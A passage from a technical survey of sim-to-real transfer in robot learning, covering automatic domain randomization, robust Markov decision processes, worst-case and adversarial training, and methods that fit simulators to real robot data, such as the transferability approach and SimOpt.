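Without randomization, learning the task in simulation took about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing. With full randomization, reaching the same performance took about 100 years of experience and 50 hours of computing. The policy trained with full randomization still achieved a median of only 13 rotations in reality, compared with 50 in simulation. It sometimes failed because the edge of a block caught in a screw hole in the hand, and the simulated hand had no screw holes. The team had little success with a ball, perhaps because they had not varied any parameters that govern rolling.

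### Automatic domain randomization

The 2018 results depended on months of manual tuning, in which researchers repeatedly changed the randomization and tested the policy on the hand. This tuning suited the hardware as it was at the time. A year later, after changes to the hand and the rest of the equipment, the same policy averaged 4.0 rotations, down from 18.8.

Akkaya and colleagues therefore developed *automatic domain randomization*, which sets the ranges during training. Each parameter i has a range from φ_i^L to φ_i^H, and the program draws its value uniformly from that range. The procedure is as follows:

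1. Start with each range closed to a single point, the value measured on the real system.
2. Choose one parameter at random and set it to one end of its range. Draw the other parameters as usual, run the policy and record the number of successes.
3. When enough results have accumulated for that end, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inward.
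4. Mix these tests with ordinary training episodes, in which the program draws every parameter at random.

The ranges widened only as fast as the policy learned to handle them. By the end of training, for example, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s² (the real value is about 9.8). Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall spread as (1/d) Σ log(φ_i^H − φ_i^L), the average logarithm of the widths of the d ranges.

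They tested the method on the block task, with ten real trials for each policy:

| Training | Mean successes in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, about 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, about 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The two 14-day runs had the same network and computing power, so their results differed because of the simulations they trained on. The simulated test used the manual ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them, and did not reveal that this policy would fail on the real hand. The longest run had wider ranges but also much more training, so its further improvement can't be attributed to the ranges alone.

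A second experiment tested whether the gradual widening mattered, or only the final width. Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges taken from different stages of an automatic run. Training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and the run with gradual widening reached high performance fastest. All these tests were in simulation. They suggest that policies can learn from some variation that seems too wide if training starts with narrower ranges. Similarly, Jakobi's failed gantry runs turned out not to prove that the task was too hard for the network.

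The same hand was then used to solve a Rubik's cube. An existing program chose the moves, and the policy only carried out the turns and flips. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. The test was a fixed sequence of 43 turns and flips, as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The best policy completed the whole sequence in 2 of 10 trials, and at least half of it in 6, when sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply the angles as well, it completed at least half in 2 trials and never finished. A policy trained with manually set randomization ranges averaged fewer than two turns and flips.

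Automatic domain randomization sets only the widths of the ranges. Researchers still have to list the parameters to randomize, and the algorithm measures progress by success in simulation. If a policy exploits a simulator error that is present at every setting, it will keep succeeding, and the ranges will keep widening without removing the error.

### Policies that work out their conditions

A policy without memory has to act the same way on a slippery table as on a rough one if both look the same at that moment. With memory, it can push the puck, observe how far it slides and adjust the next push. Peng and colleagues describe this as system identification built into the policy. They gave the true friction and mass only to a second network, which estimated future reward and was used only during training. This makes training easier without giving the policy information that the real robot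 could not supply.

The OpenAI team found several signs that the hand's policies inferred their conditions in this way. In the block task, the LSTM policy had a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, while two policies without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3. In a simulation with no randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well, so the need for memory came from the varied conditions rather than the task itself. Part of the benefit could still have come from smoothing out noisy readings and coping with delays, because the randomization also included noise and delays.

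Akkaya and colleagues tested for adaptation more directly by having the Rubik's cube policy flip a simulated cube 50 times in each of 10,000 trials. Flips took between 5 and 6 seconds on average at the start of a trial and about 1.6 seconds less later on. Erasing the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips slowed the next flips, but the policy then sped up again. Redrawing the physical parameters at those points instead had a similar effect but also caused more drops, probably because the policy was still adapted to the old conditions.

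When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint partway through a trial, drops became much more frequent, then gradually declined. The policy never quite matched its performance in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. They suggest that its memory may still have contained outdated information, or that it needed more time.

Small separate networks were trained to predict, from the policy's memory, whether a given parameter was above or below average. At the start of an episode, their accuracy was no better than chance. After a few seconds, they were right about the cube's size more than 80% of the time, but in the Rubik's cube task they were right about its mass only 50 to 60% of the time. The policies trained with the widest variation held the most information about size. In the block task, accuracy on size rose from 68% with the narrowest ranges to 83% with the widest.

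This kind of evidence shows that the memory contains information about size, but not that the policy uses it. A network that stores past fingertip positions will also hold some information about the size of the object between them, whether or not the policy uses it. The slowdown after the memory was erased is better evidence that the policy uses what it stores. Together, the two findings make a good case that the policy identified some properties of its surroundings and acted on them.

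Under Jakobi's recipe, a controller had to ignore the arbitrary parts of a simulation and tolerate errors in the parts that modelled reality. Random textures serve the first purpose, and a good detector ignores them. But a policy with memory can estimate the friction and act accordingly, so it doesn't need a single way of acting that tolerates every friction. This usually improves performance and avoids the excessive caution that wide variation would otherwise cause.

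It also weakens the protection against condition-specific details. Suppose the simulator allows an impossible grip when friction is very high. A policy without memory that uses the grip gains in those episodes but loses in all the others. A policy with memory can use the grip only when friction seems high, like strategy C in the invented example. Real hardware never matches any single draw exactly, so the policy could respond to a real robot as if it were one of those high-friction simulations, although none of these experiments checked for this error.

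Later work kept much of this approach. Muratore and colleagues describe a two-legged robot that learned to walk in simulations with varied physics and terrain. Its developers considered both the random terrain and the network's memory crucial. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which describes a simulator that runs on graphics processors, includes the block task with OpenAI's choice of observations, for networks with and without memory. The variant that learned fastest had no randomization, which is consistent with the slowdown OpenAI had measured, but it also used different observations.

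### What changed since the 1990s

Muratore and colleagues name Jakobi as a forerunner but see one key difference, which is that recent methods directly change the simulator's parameters. The contrast is fair for the 1995 experiments, which only added noise to sensors and motors. It fits the T-maze experiment less well, because Jakobi redrew the sensor model's constants in every trial, and other differences between his work and recent methods are larger.

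| | Thompson's multi-chip tests | Jakobi's minimal simulations | Domain randomization, 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what varies | The experimenter chooses chips and temperatures, and manufacturing adds differences that nobody listed | The designer, after dividing the simulation into what a controller may use and what it must ignore | The designer, from the settings of a general-purpose simulator; an algorithm may set the ranges |
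| Conditions sampled | Four or five chips for every candidate | Ten new draws for each evaluation in the T-maze | A new draw for each episode, millions in all for the hand |
| Unrealistic values | Impossible, since every test is physical | Deliberate for the arbitrary parts, slight variation for the rest | Deliberate for textures; often very wide but physically possible for dynamics |
| Real hardware | In every evaluation | For measurements and the final test | For measurements, the final test and often tuning in between |

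A controller could get through the T-maze's ten trials by chance. The hand's policy trained for about 100 simulated years in episodes of 400 seconds or less, so it trained on at least seven million sets of parameters, and a lucky draw can hardly affect the outcome. But even a very large sample from p provides no information about conditions that p leaves out, and a handful of real chips may differ in ways that no simulator has a setting for.

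Muratore and colleagues note that training images with patterns found on no real object have made detectors more robust, but that no research has shown a benefit from physically impossible dynamics, such as negative masses. Impossible dynamics can also make the simulation unstable. Gravity of 6 m/s², by contrast, is wrong for Earth but still gives consistent physics.

The phrase "trained entirely in simulation" can also understate the real robot's contribution. OpenAI's 2018 policy used no real data in training, but the researchers changed the randomization ranges when a policy failed on the real robot hand. In effect, they ran a slow search over the ranges, using performance on the real robot as the score. This can catch an artefact shared by all the simulations, which no simulated test would reveal, but only if somebody recognises why the robot failed.

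Using a general-purpose simulator saves the work of writing a new one, but it calculates the physics the same way in every episode. Randomizing friction coefficients and masses doesn't change the formula for friction, or the length of the time step unless the program varies that too. By Jakobi's standards, both need random variation if a controller might exploit them. Muratore and colleagues report notable differences when researchers moved a policy from one physics engine to another, and attribute such differences mainly to the engines' solvers and their models of friction and contact. Random forces like those OpenAI used will disrupt exploits that need precise movements, but not those that tolerate small pushes.

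## Training for the worst case, 2005 to 2026

Domain randomization trains a policy for its average return, so a policy can score well despite failing badly in a few simulations. *Robust reinforcement learning* trains a policy for its worst or near-worst result over a set of possible environments. Thompson and Layzell had used the same principle in 2000, when they scored each circuit on the chip where it performed worst. The mathematical theory came from a different problem, planning with probabilities estimated from data.

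### Planning against an opponent

The standard model for such planning is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The system then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A planner who knows P can find the best policy from the Bellman equation

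V(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is the highest expected return obtainable from state s.

The planner usually has only an estimate of P, and the best policy for the estimate may do much worse in reality. Iyengar, in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), therefore replaced the single estimate with an *uncertainty set* 𝒫, which contains every P that the planner considers possible. (Iyengar's work also reached a journal in 2005.) The goal is the policy π that solves

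max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} R(π, P)

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted return. This is a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the member of 𝒫 where that policy does worst.

If the real system is in the set 𝒫, the policy will do at least as well as the calculated worst case, but there is no such guarantee for a system outside it. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build the set from recorded observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The guarantee then holds with at least that confidence.

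Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to the field, that finding the worst case over a general uncertainty set can be NP-hard, even for one fixed policy. An efficient method for this would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists widely regard as intractable.

### The rectangularity assumption

The problem becomes manageable if the opponent's choice in one state places no limit on its choices in other states. The uncertainty set is then a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals, and is called *rectangular*. In Iyengar's version there is one set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action, and the robust Bellman equation is

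V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The planner starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Iyengar's robust calculation took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one on random problems with 500 states, and almost five times as long on those with 2,000.

For some sets, the worst case is equivalent to a penalty on uncertain outcomes, which links robustness to regularization (adding a penalty to an objective to discourage fragile solutions). Suppose that q is the estimated distribution of the next state, and that 𝒫(s, a) contains every p with Σ (p(s′) − q(s′))²/q(s′) ≤ t. Let v(s′) be the reward plus the discounted future value if the next state is s′. Iyengar's result then reduces to

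min_p E_p[v] = E_q[v] − √(t · Var_q[v])

provided that none of the worst-case probabilities would have to be negative. For example, an action that gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 9 and a variance of 9. With t = 0.04, its worst case is 9 − 0.6 = 8.4. An ordinary planner prefers this action to a certain 8.5, and a robust planner prefers the certain 8.5.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus to encourage varied actions. This bonus can be interpreted similarly, as training for worst-case errors in the reward. For a single decision, maximizing expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy is the same as maximizing the worst-case expected reward when an opponent chooses a probability distribution q over the actions and adds −α log q(a) to the reward for action a. A policy that always picks the same action gets no bonus, because the opponent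 can assign that action probability 1.

Rectangularity can make a planner too cautious, because it lets the opponent combine choices that could never occur together. In Iyengar's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mixture. But a rectangular set lets the opponent assume a different mixture for each announcement. The opponent can assume that all 60 other balls are green for the first, so the chance of "not green" is 1/3, and that all 60 are blue for the second, so a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. A bet on red then appears to win with probability 1/9 instead of 1/3.

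A robot on a floor of unknown friction has the same problem. The friction is probably similar across the floor, but a rectangular set allows it to be low wherever the robot needs grip and high wherever it needs to slide. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that uncertainties in different states are often correlated, and that the usual Bellman methods do not work for sets that represent this correlation.

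The opponent can either choose the environment once or change it over time. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui would have preferred a fixed environment, since data are easier to interpret when the system stays the same. They solved the changing version because the fixed one seemed too hard.

The difference matters for policies with memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one environment only the first action leads to a reward of 1, and in the other only the second does. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 4.74. A policy without memory can guarantee only half, 2.37, by choosing at random. A policy that remembers the first result can choose correctly in every later round and guarantee 4.29. If the opponent could switch environments each round, the memory would be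 useless. Memory also helps under domain randomization, because the physical parameters usually stay fixed for a whole episode.

### Training on the worst tenth of the simulations

The robust Bellman equation needs a list of states, which is impractical for a robot with many continuously moving joints. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, kept the random simulators of domain randomization but trained only on the worst results. Their objective is the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst fraction ε of the simulators. With ε = 1 this is ordinary domain randomization, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Each iteration has four steps:

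1. Draw random parameters for 240 simulators.
2. Run one episode in each with the current policy.
3. Rank the episodes by return.
4. Update the policy using only the worst fraction ε of them, which is 24 episodes if ε = 0.1.

Using a small ε from the start made learning unstable, probably because the worst episodes contain few examples of good behaviour to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore ran the first 100 iterations with ε = 1 and the next 100 with the smaller value. The ranking of episodes is only approximate, because an episode can go badly due to an unlucky start rather than difficult physics.

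The main test was a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward as fast as possible. The torso mass varied from 3 to 9, and the friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied as well. Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values:

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
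| Random simulators, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Random simulators, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Random simulators, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomizing the simulators nearly doubled the mean. Training on the worst tenth then more than doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by only 5%. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the mean again and barely improved the 5th percentile. Each update used only 12 episodes at that setting, so noisier learning may have cancelled out the benefit of the stricter objective.

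In another test, the torso mass stayed at 6 throughout training while the other three parameters varied. The resulting policy still worked over a broad range of masses, but a narrower one than when the mass also varied during training.

### Three objectives applied to one exploit

In the earlier invented example, strategy A always scores 0.8, and strategy B scores 1.0 where its accident holds and 0.1 elsewhere. The table gives B's score under each objective:

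| Conditions without the accident | B's average | Average of B's worst tenth | B's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B beats A whenever B scores above 0.8. B has the better tail average when the accident is missing from less than 2ε/9 of the conditions. This threshold is 22% for the ordinary average and 2.2% for the worst tenth. B still wins under all three objectives if the accident is a shared artefact, as in the last row.

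Strategy C uses the exploit only where it detects the accident, and otherwise plays A. Training on the average rewards C every time it uses the exploit. If at least a tenth of the conditions lack the accident, training on the worst tenth does not reward the exploit, because the episodes where it helps are not among the worst. But training on the worst tenth does not penalize the exploit either, so C can survive if it arises for some other reason.

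### Training a second agent to cause failures

Random sampling may never produce the condition in which a policy fails. If that condition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, about 79% of batches of 240 simulators will not include it. Harmful sequences of disturbances are even harder to find by chance. A hundred random pushes to the left or right mostly cancel out, so their total is typically about ten times the size of one push, while an opponent who always pushes the same way reaches a total of a hundred times the size of one push.

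Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second neural network to find such pushes. They reasoned that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, if a floor has more friction than the simulator assumes, the effect is an extra force on the foot against its motion. The first network, the protagonist, controls the robot. The second, the adversary, applies forces of limited strength to chosen parts of its body, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternates between two phases:

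1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the protagonist for some iterations.
2. Keep the protagonist fixed and train the adversary for some iterations.

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies for each from different random starts. The baseline used the same learning algorithm without an adversary. In tests without disturbances, the best policy trained with an adversary had a higher return than the best baseline policy for a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah (5,444 versus 5,093) and for a walking robot (5,854 versus 5,418). The returns were equal for balancing a pole on a cart, and adversarial training gave returns about 1% lower for a swimmer and a hopper. The policies trained with an adversary also coped better with changed masses and friction, and with a new adversary trained to defeat them.

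When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction the cart was moving. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole, and could run out of track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have slowed down.

These results support training with disturbances, but they do not show that the disturbances have to come from an adversary, because the baseline had none. A comparison with random forces of the same strength would have separated the effect of the adversary from the effect of disturbances in general.

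### Where one adversary falls short

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, compared adversaries with domain randomization and found that a single adversary did not consistently make policies more robust. A new adversary could easily defeat a policy trained against an old one. Their adversaries altered the robot's motor commands, while Pinto's pushed on its body, so the experiments did not exactly repeat Pinto's.

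They explain the weakness with a robot that has to walk east in a wind from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north at some stage of training, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops, the robot may still lean and fall over. The adversary's fixed choice of direction is a shared artefact, present in every episode until the adversary changes.

To solve this, they trained several adversaries at once and drew one at random for each episode. If the robot learns to cancel one adversary's wind, another adversary can gain by blowing from the other side, so the robot has to move in a way that withstands both. On simulated hopping, running and four-legged robots, this produced more robust policies than a single adversary and performed about as well as domain randomization. That is a strong result because the randomized policies had trained on the same ranges of mass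 and friction that the researchers used to choose their settings, while the adversaries could not change mass or friction.

Adversarial training is also harder to monitor because the score depends on the strength of both the protagonist and the adversary, so a high score during training may only mean that the adversary is weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings based on performance on a separate set of tasks.

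Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces from the adversary made learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary could prevent any success. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that variants of Pinto's method did poorly on both safety and efficiency in simulated driving, probably because the adversary became too strong for the protagonist to recover. Results were much more consistent when the players learned from averaged past behaviour and the adversary had a partly cooperative reward. The researchers left tests on their real vehicle for later.

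Later work has tried to control this imbalance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) replaces the simultaneous-move game with one in which a leader moves first and anticipates the other player's response. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes the instability to adversaries that learn faster than protagonists and so produce overly aggressive disturbances. Its method uses the ratio of the cost to the size of the disturbance, so an adversary gains little from just making the disturbance larger.

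### What an adversary cannot change

An adversary can only make the changes its designer allows. Pinto's adversary could push the simulated swimmer, but it could not change how the simulator calculated movement. If a policy gained speed from numerical errors, as Karl Sims's twitching creatures did, the same errors would be available under every push. At most, the pushes would disrupt fragile versions of the exploit. An adversary may also exploit the simulator, wasting the protagonist's training on disturbances that are physically impossible.

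Robustness sometimes extends to parameters that training did not vary, such as torso mass in the EPOpt test. A heavier torso probably affects hopping in some of the same ways as changes in damping and inertia, which training did vary. A numerical integration error may have effects unlike those of any varied parameter, so there is much less reason to expect protection against it.

An adversary can also miss failures inside its set. It learns by trial and error, so it improves most easily when small changes to its push make the protagonist perform slightly worse. If one narrow combination causes a sudden failure and nearby combinations do no harm, the adversary gets no feedback to guide it toward the failure and may do no better than random sampling. Solving the robust Bellman equation, by contrast, gives the exact worst case.

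Scoring a circuit by the worst of four chips also gives the exact worst case for those chips, because the experimenter can test all four. But nobody could search for a fifth chip on which the circuit would do worse. An adversary in a simulator can search an enormous number of conditions, but only along the dimensions its designer thought of.

### The cost of caution

The main objection to worst-case training is that it gives up too much performance under ordinary conditions. *Robust Adaptive Markov Decision Processes in Multi-vehicle Applications* (How, Bertuccelli and Bethke, 2009) warns that robust policies can be "extremely conservative" on the real system, and combines them with policies that adapt. The rectangularity assumption makes policies more conservative, which *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes as a known drawback.

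The loss in ordinary performance can be modest, however. Iyengar tested robust policies on random problems in which the planner had to decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. With uncertainty sets at 95% confidence, the robust policy's return was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's if the estimated probabilities were correct, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, but describes the experiments as preliminary.

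How cautious a policy becomes depends partly on the shape of the uncertainty set. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that giving each probability its own interval describes statistical error poorly and leads to very cautious policies. They recommend sets based on how well each distribution fits the data as a whole, which exclude cases where many estimates are badly wrong at once. Grand-Clément discusses sets that are not fully rectangular, including one called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", which limits how many of the probabilities can deviate from their estimates.

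A single condition that no policy can handle can also make a worst-case objective useless. If every policy scores 0 there, every policy has the same worst case, and the objective can't separate good policies from bad ones. One broken chip among Thompson and Layzell's four would have had the same effect. EPOpt is less vulnerable because it averages over the worst tenth, and impossible conditions may be only a small part of that tenth.

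Another approach is to minimize *regret*, the difference between a policy's score in a condition and the best possible score in that condition. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013) develops this as an alternative to maximizing the worst-case score. A condition in which every policy does equally badly then doesn't affect the choice of policy, because every policy has a regret of 0 there.

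But minimizing the largest regret can lead to exploits that optimizing for the worst case would rule out. Suppose that strategy B scored 2.0, instead of 1.0, where the accident it exploits is present. A's regret there would be 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, while B's regret elsewhere would still be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Minimizing the largest regret would therefore select B, even though B fails wherever the accident is missing. Optimizing for the worst case would still select A, because only each strategy's lowest score counts, and A's is 0.8 while B's is 0.1.

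## Fitting simulations to the real robot, 2006 to 2026

Random variation and worst-case training cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. A test on the real robot includes everything that affects it, but real tests are slow and a search needs thousands of evaluations. Researchers therefore used a few real tests to correct the simulator, to find out which of its predictions to trust, or to decide what to randomize and how much.

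The traditional approach is *system identification*, which estimates a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. Muratore and colleagues point out that the same measurements can show how uncertain each estimate is, which gives a designer a natural range for randomizing that parameter. But even perfectly measured parameters do not make up for effects the simulator leaves out.

### A robot that models its own body

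Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines*, applied system identification to the robot's body plan. Their robot had four legs, eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors, and its program started without a description of how the parts were connected. The program worked as follows:

1. Make a random movement and record how the body tilts.
2. Search for 15 simulated bodies, called *self-models*, that would have tilted in the same way.
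3. Search for a new movement on which the 15 self-models disagree as much as possible.
4. Make that movement, add the result to the record and return to step 2.
5. After 16 movements, take the most accurate self-model and evolve a way of walking in it.

Step 3 saves real tests, because a movement cannot rule out any self-model if they all predict the same tilt. The program found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs. Two versions that chose movements at random, with the same number of movements and about the same computing, found it in 7 and 8. Luck could explain part of that difference, but the advantage was clearer after the robot lost part of a leg. The average error in the estimated length of the damaged leg was 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions.

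Bongard and colleagues then evolved 30 gaits in one self-model and tried each on the robot. The robot tended to move forward with these gaits but not with 30 random movement patterns. The distances it moved did not match the predictions, and they thought friction was one likely reason. They had chosen the self-model from the best of their 30 runs, the one whose candidates agreed most closely, so a typical run would probably have led to worse gaits.

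The search could change only the arrangement and size of the limbs, so any error in the simulator's friction would appear in all 15 self-models, and more tilt data could not correct it.

### Learning which predictions to trust

Another approach is to leave the simulator as it is and learn where it is wrong. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain this *transferability approach* with a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. The score was the distance covered in 10 seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits from simulation averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm in reality, and the real distances varied widely.

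With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map all the possible gaits. They ran about 5,500 tests on the robot and as many in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. Some of the highest simulated scores came from gaits that barely worked on the robot. But many other gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, so a search in the simulator could find a good gait if it avoided the regions where the simulator was wrong.

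Nobody would normally run 5,500 real tests, so the method estimates the simulator's errors from about ten:

1. Simulate a population of 40 gaits and evolve it as usual.
2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the real robot.
3. Measure how far the robot's real path differs from its simulated path.
4. Predict this difference for untested gaits by averaging the measured differences, giving more weight to tested gaits that behave similarly in simulation.
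5. Select for both a long simulated distance and a small predicted difference.
6. After 200 generations, take the gait with the longest simulated distance among those that meet a set standard of predicted agreement.

Step 4 compares gaits by their simulated distance, the average height of the body and its final heading. These simple measures can be enough because simulators often fail in recognizable ways. For example, many make robots bounce unrealistically high, and a program can learn from a few tests that the simulation is unreliable for any gait in which the body rises above a certain height. Predicting the real distance directly would be harder, because the program would have to learn the physics of walking from the same few tests.

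The results support this reasoning. Gaits from the transferability approach travelled farther on the real robot than those from any other method tested. Programs that learned to predict the real distance did not do significantly better than a search run entirely on the robot with 20 tests. However, the transferability approach did not find the best real gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm. It rejects a gait that works well in reality if the simulator predicts its path badly, just as mixtrinsic evolution rejects circuits that rely on physics missing from the simulator.

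Mouret and colleagues criticize Jakobi's envelope of noise for lacking a general method of choosing what to randomize, which they consider especially hard for legged robots. Their own approach doesn't require a list of possible errors. An artefact present in every random variation of the simulation shows up as soon as a gait that exploits it runs on the robot. But ten tests can miss an artefact, and the prediction can fail if two gaits look alike in simulation and only one exploits it.

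Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the approach to a small humanoid robot, the DARwIn-OP, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. The approach can also replace some simulated tests. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues address controllers that evolve in one or a few environments and may fail in others. Their slow, accurate evaluation is a test in many environments, and their fast, less accurate one is a test in a few.

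### Damage, and a real test that gave false scores

A simulation of an intact robot is a poor model of that robot after it loses a leg. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, used this mismatch to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. Gaits that depend on the missing leg travel far in simulation but not in reality, while gaits that hardly use it do about equally well in both. Selecting for agreement between simulation and reality therefore favours gaits that do not need the leg, and the robot can recover without diagnosing what is broken.

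The controller had 24 settings with five possible values each, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Each run took about 20 minutes and used 25 real tests. A standard gait carried the undamaged robot 78 cm in three seconds, but at most 26 cm after any of five kinds of damage. The new gaits were faster than the standard gait in all five cases, and typically about three times as fast as gaits that other methods found with the same number of real tests.

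Each case had only five runs, and when the robot lost a hind leg, the advantage over a simple local search was not statistically significant. In that case, about half of the real tests tipped the robot over, and the program discarded them. Those tests were useful evidence, because the method needs to avoid gaits that topple the real robot but not the simulated one.

Koos and colleagues also tried a version of the 2006 self-modelling algorithm, which found no working gait for the damaged robot. Some of its self-models had the wrong body, and gaits evolved in others did not work on the real robot. This supports learning where a simulator fails rather than trying to repair it, although the test was harder than the original experiment because the robot had to rely on its own sensors.

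Those measurements could be wrong too. The robot estimated how far it had walked using a depth camera and mapping software. The local search optimized this estimate directly, and in several runs it found gaits that made the software greatly overestimate the distance. Because the tests ran on a real robot, the flaw was in the scoring rather than in simulated physics. Koos and colleagues could detect it because a separate motion-capture system measured the true distance.

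Koos and colleagues' own method was less vulnerable to gaits that inflated the camera's distance estimate, because it used the camera only to check the simulation. An inflated estimate no longer matched the simulated distance, so selection worked against the gait. A gait could still pass if the camera and the simulator overestimated its distance by similar amounts, but this was much less likely than an overestimate by one of them, because their errors had different causes. The check could also reject good gaits. When the robot walked with the standard gait after losing a middle leg, the software reported 4 cm and the motion-capture system 15 cm. That 11 cm error exceeds the 10 cm difference that Koos and colleagues allowed when they chose a final gait.

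### SimOpt: fitting the distribution to recordings

Designers usually choose the distribution for domain randomization by hand. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, fit it to recordings of the real robot with an algorithm called SimOpt. As before, ξ is a list of simulator parameters. SimOpt draws ξ from a normal distribution, which has a mean and a covariance matrix. The matrix records how much each parameter varies and which parameters tend to vary together. The algorithm has six steps:

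1. Choose an initial mean and a fairly narrow spread.
2. Train a policy on simulators drawn from this distribution, as in ordinary domain randomization.
3. Run the policy on the real robot three times and record what the sensors observe.
4. Draw 9,600 new sets of parameters, run the same policy in each simulator, and calculate how much the simulated observations differ from the real ones.
5. Move the distribution towards the parameters that gave the smallest differences. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times with the same recordings.
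6. Return to step 2 with the new distribution.

The difference in step 4 is

D = w₁ Σ |W(o_sim − o_real)| + w₂ Σ ‖W(o_sim − o_real)‖²

where the sums run over the time steps, o_sim and o_real are the simulated and real observations, and W sets how much each kind of observation counts. The constants w₁ and w₂ balance the two terms, the second of which penalizes large differences more heavily. One task was to swing a peg on a soft rope into a slanted hole. In that task, the position of the peg had a weight of 1 and the robot's joint angles had weights of 0.05. The program also smoothed the comparison over time, so that a movement slightly early or late would not count as a large error.

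Step 5 gives each set of parameters a weight proportional to exp(−D/η), where η controls how strongly the update favours small differences. Suppose the program tries rope dampings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their differences D from the real recording are 3, 2 and 1, and η = 1. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the mean damping moves from 0.3 to about 0.42.

SimOpt also limits how far the distribution can move in one update, because the policy trained only on the old distribution and may behave erratically in very different simulators. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a measure of how much they differ, must not exceed a constant ε. For a single parameter whose spread stays the same, the divergence is (change in mean)²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. The experiments used ε = 1, so the mean of such a parameter can move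 by at most √2 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations.

The first task was to put a peg in a hole, and the real robot missed at first. After two rounds of SimOpt, which used six real runs, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The second task was to open a drawer. The first policy pushed the handle from below with one finger until the force opened the gripper. After one round of SimOpt, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

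Running the latest policy in every round matters because training can lead each new policy to exploit a different simulator error. A recording made before training would show only how the robot behaves under a different policy. SimOpt tests the behaviour that training has produced, as the transferability approach does when it tests gaits from the current population.

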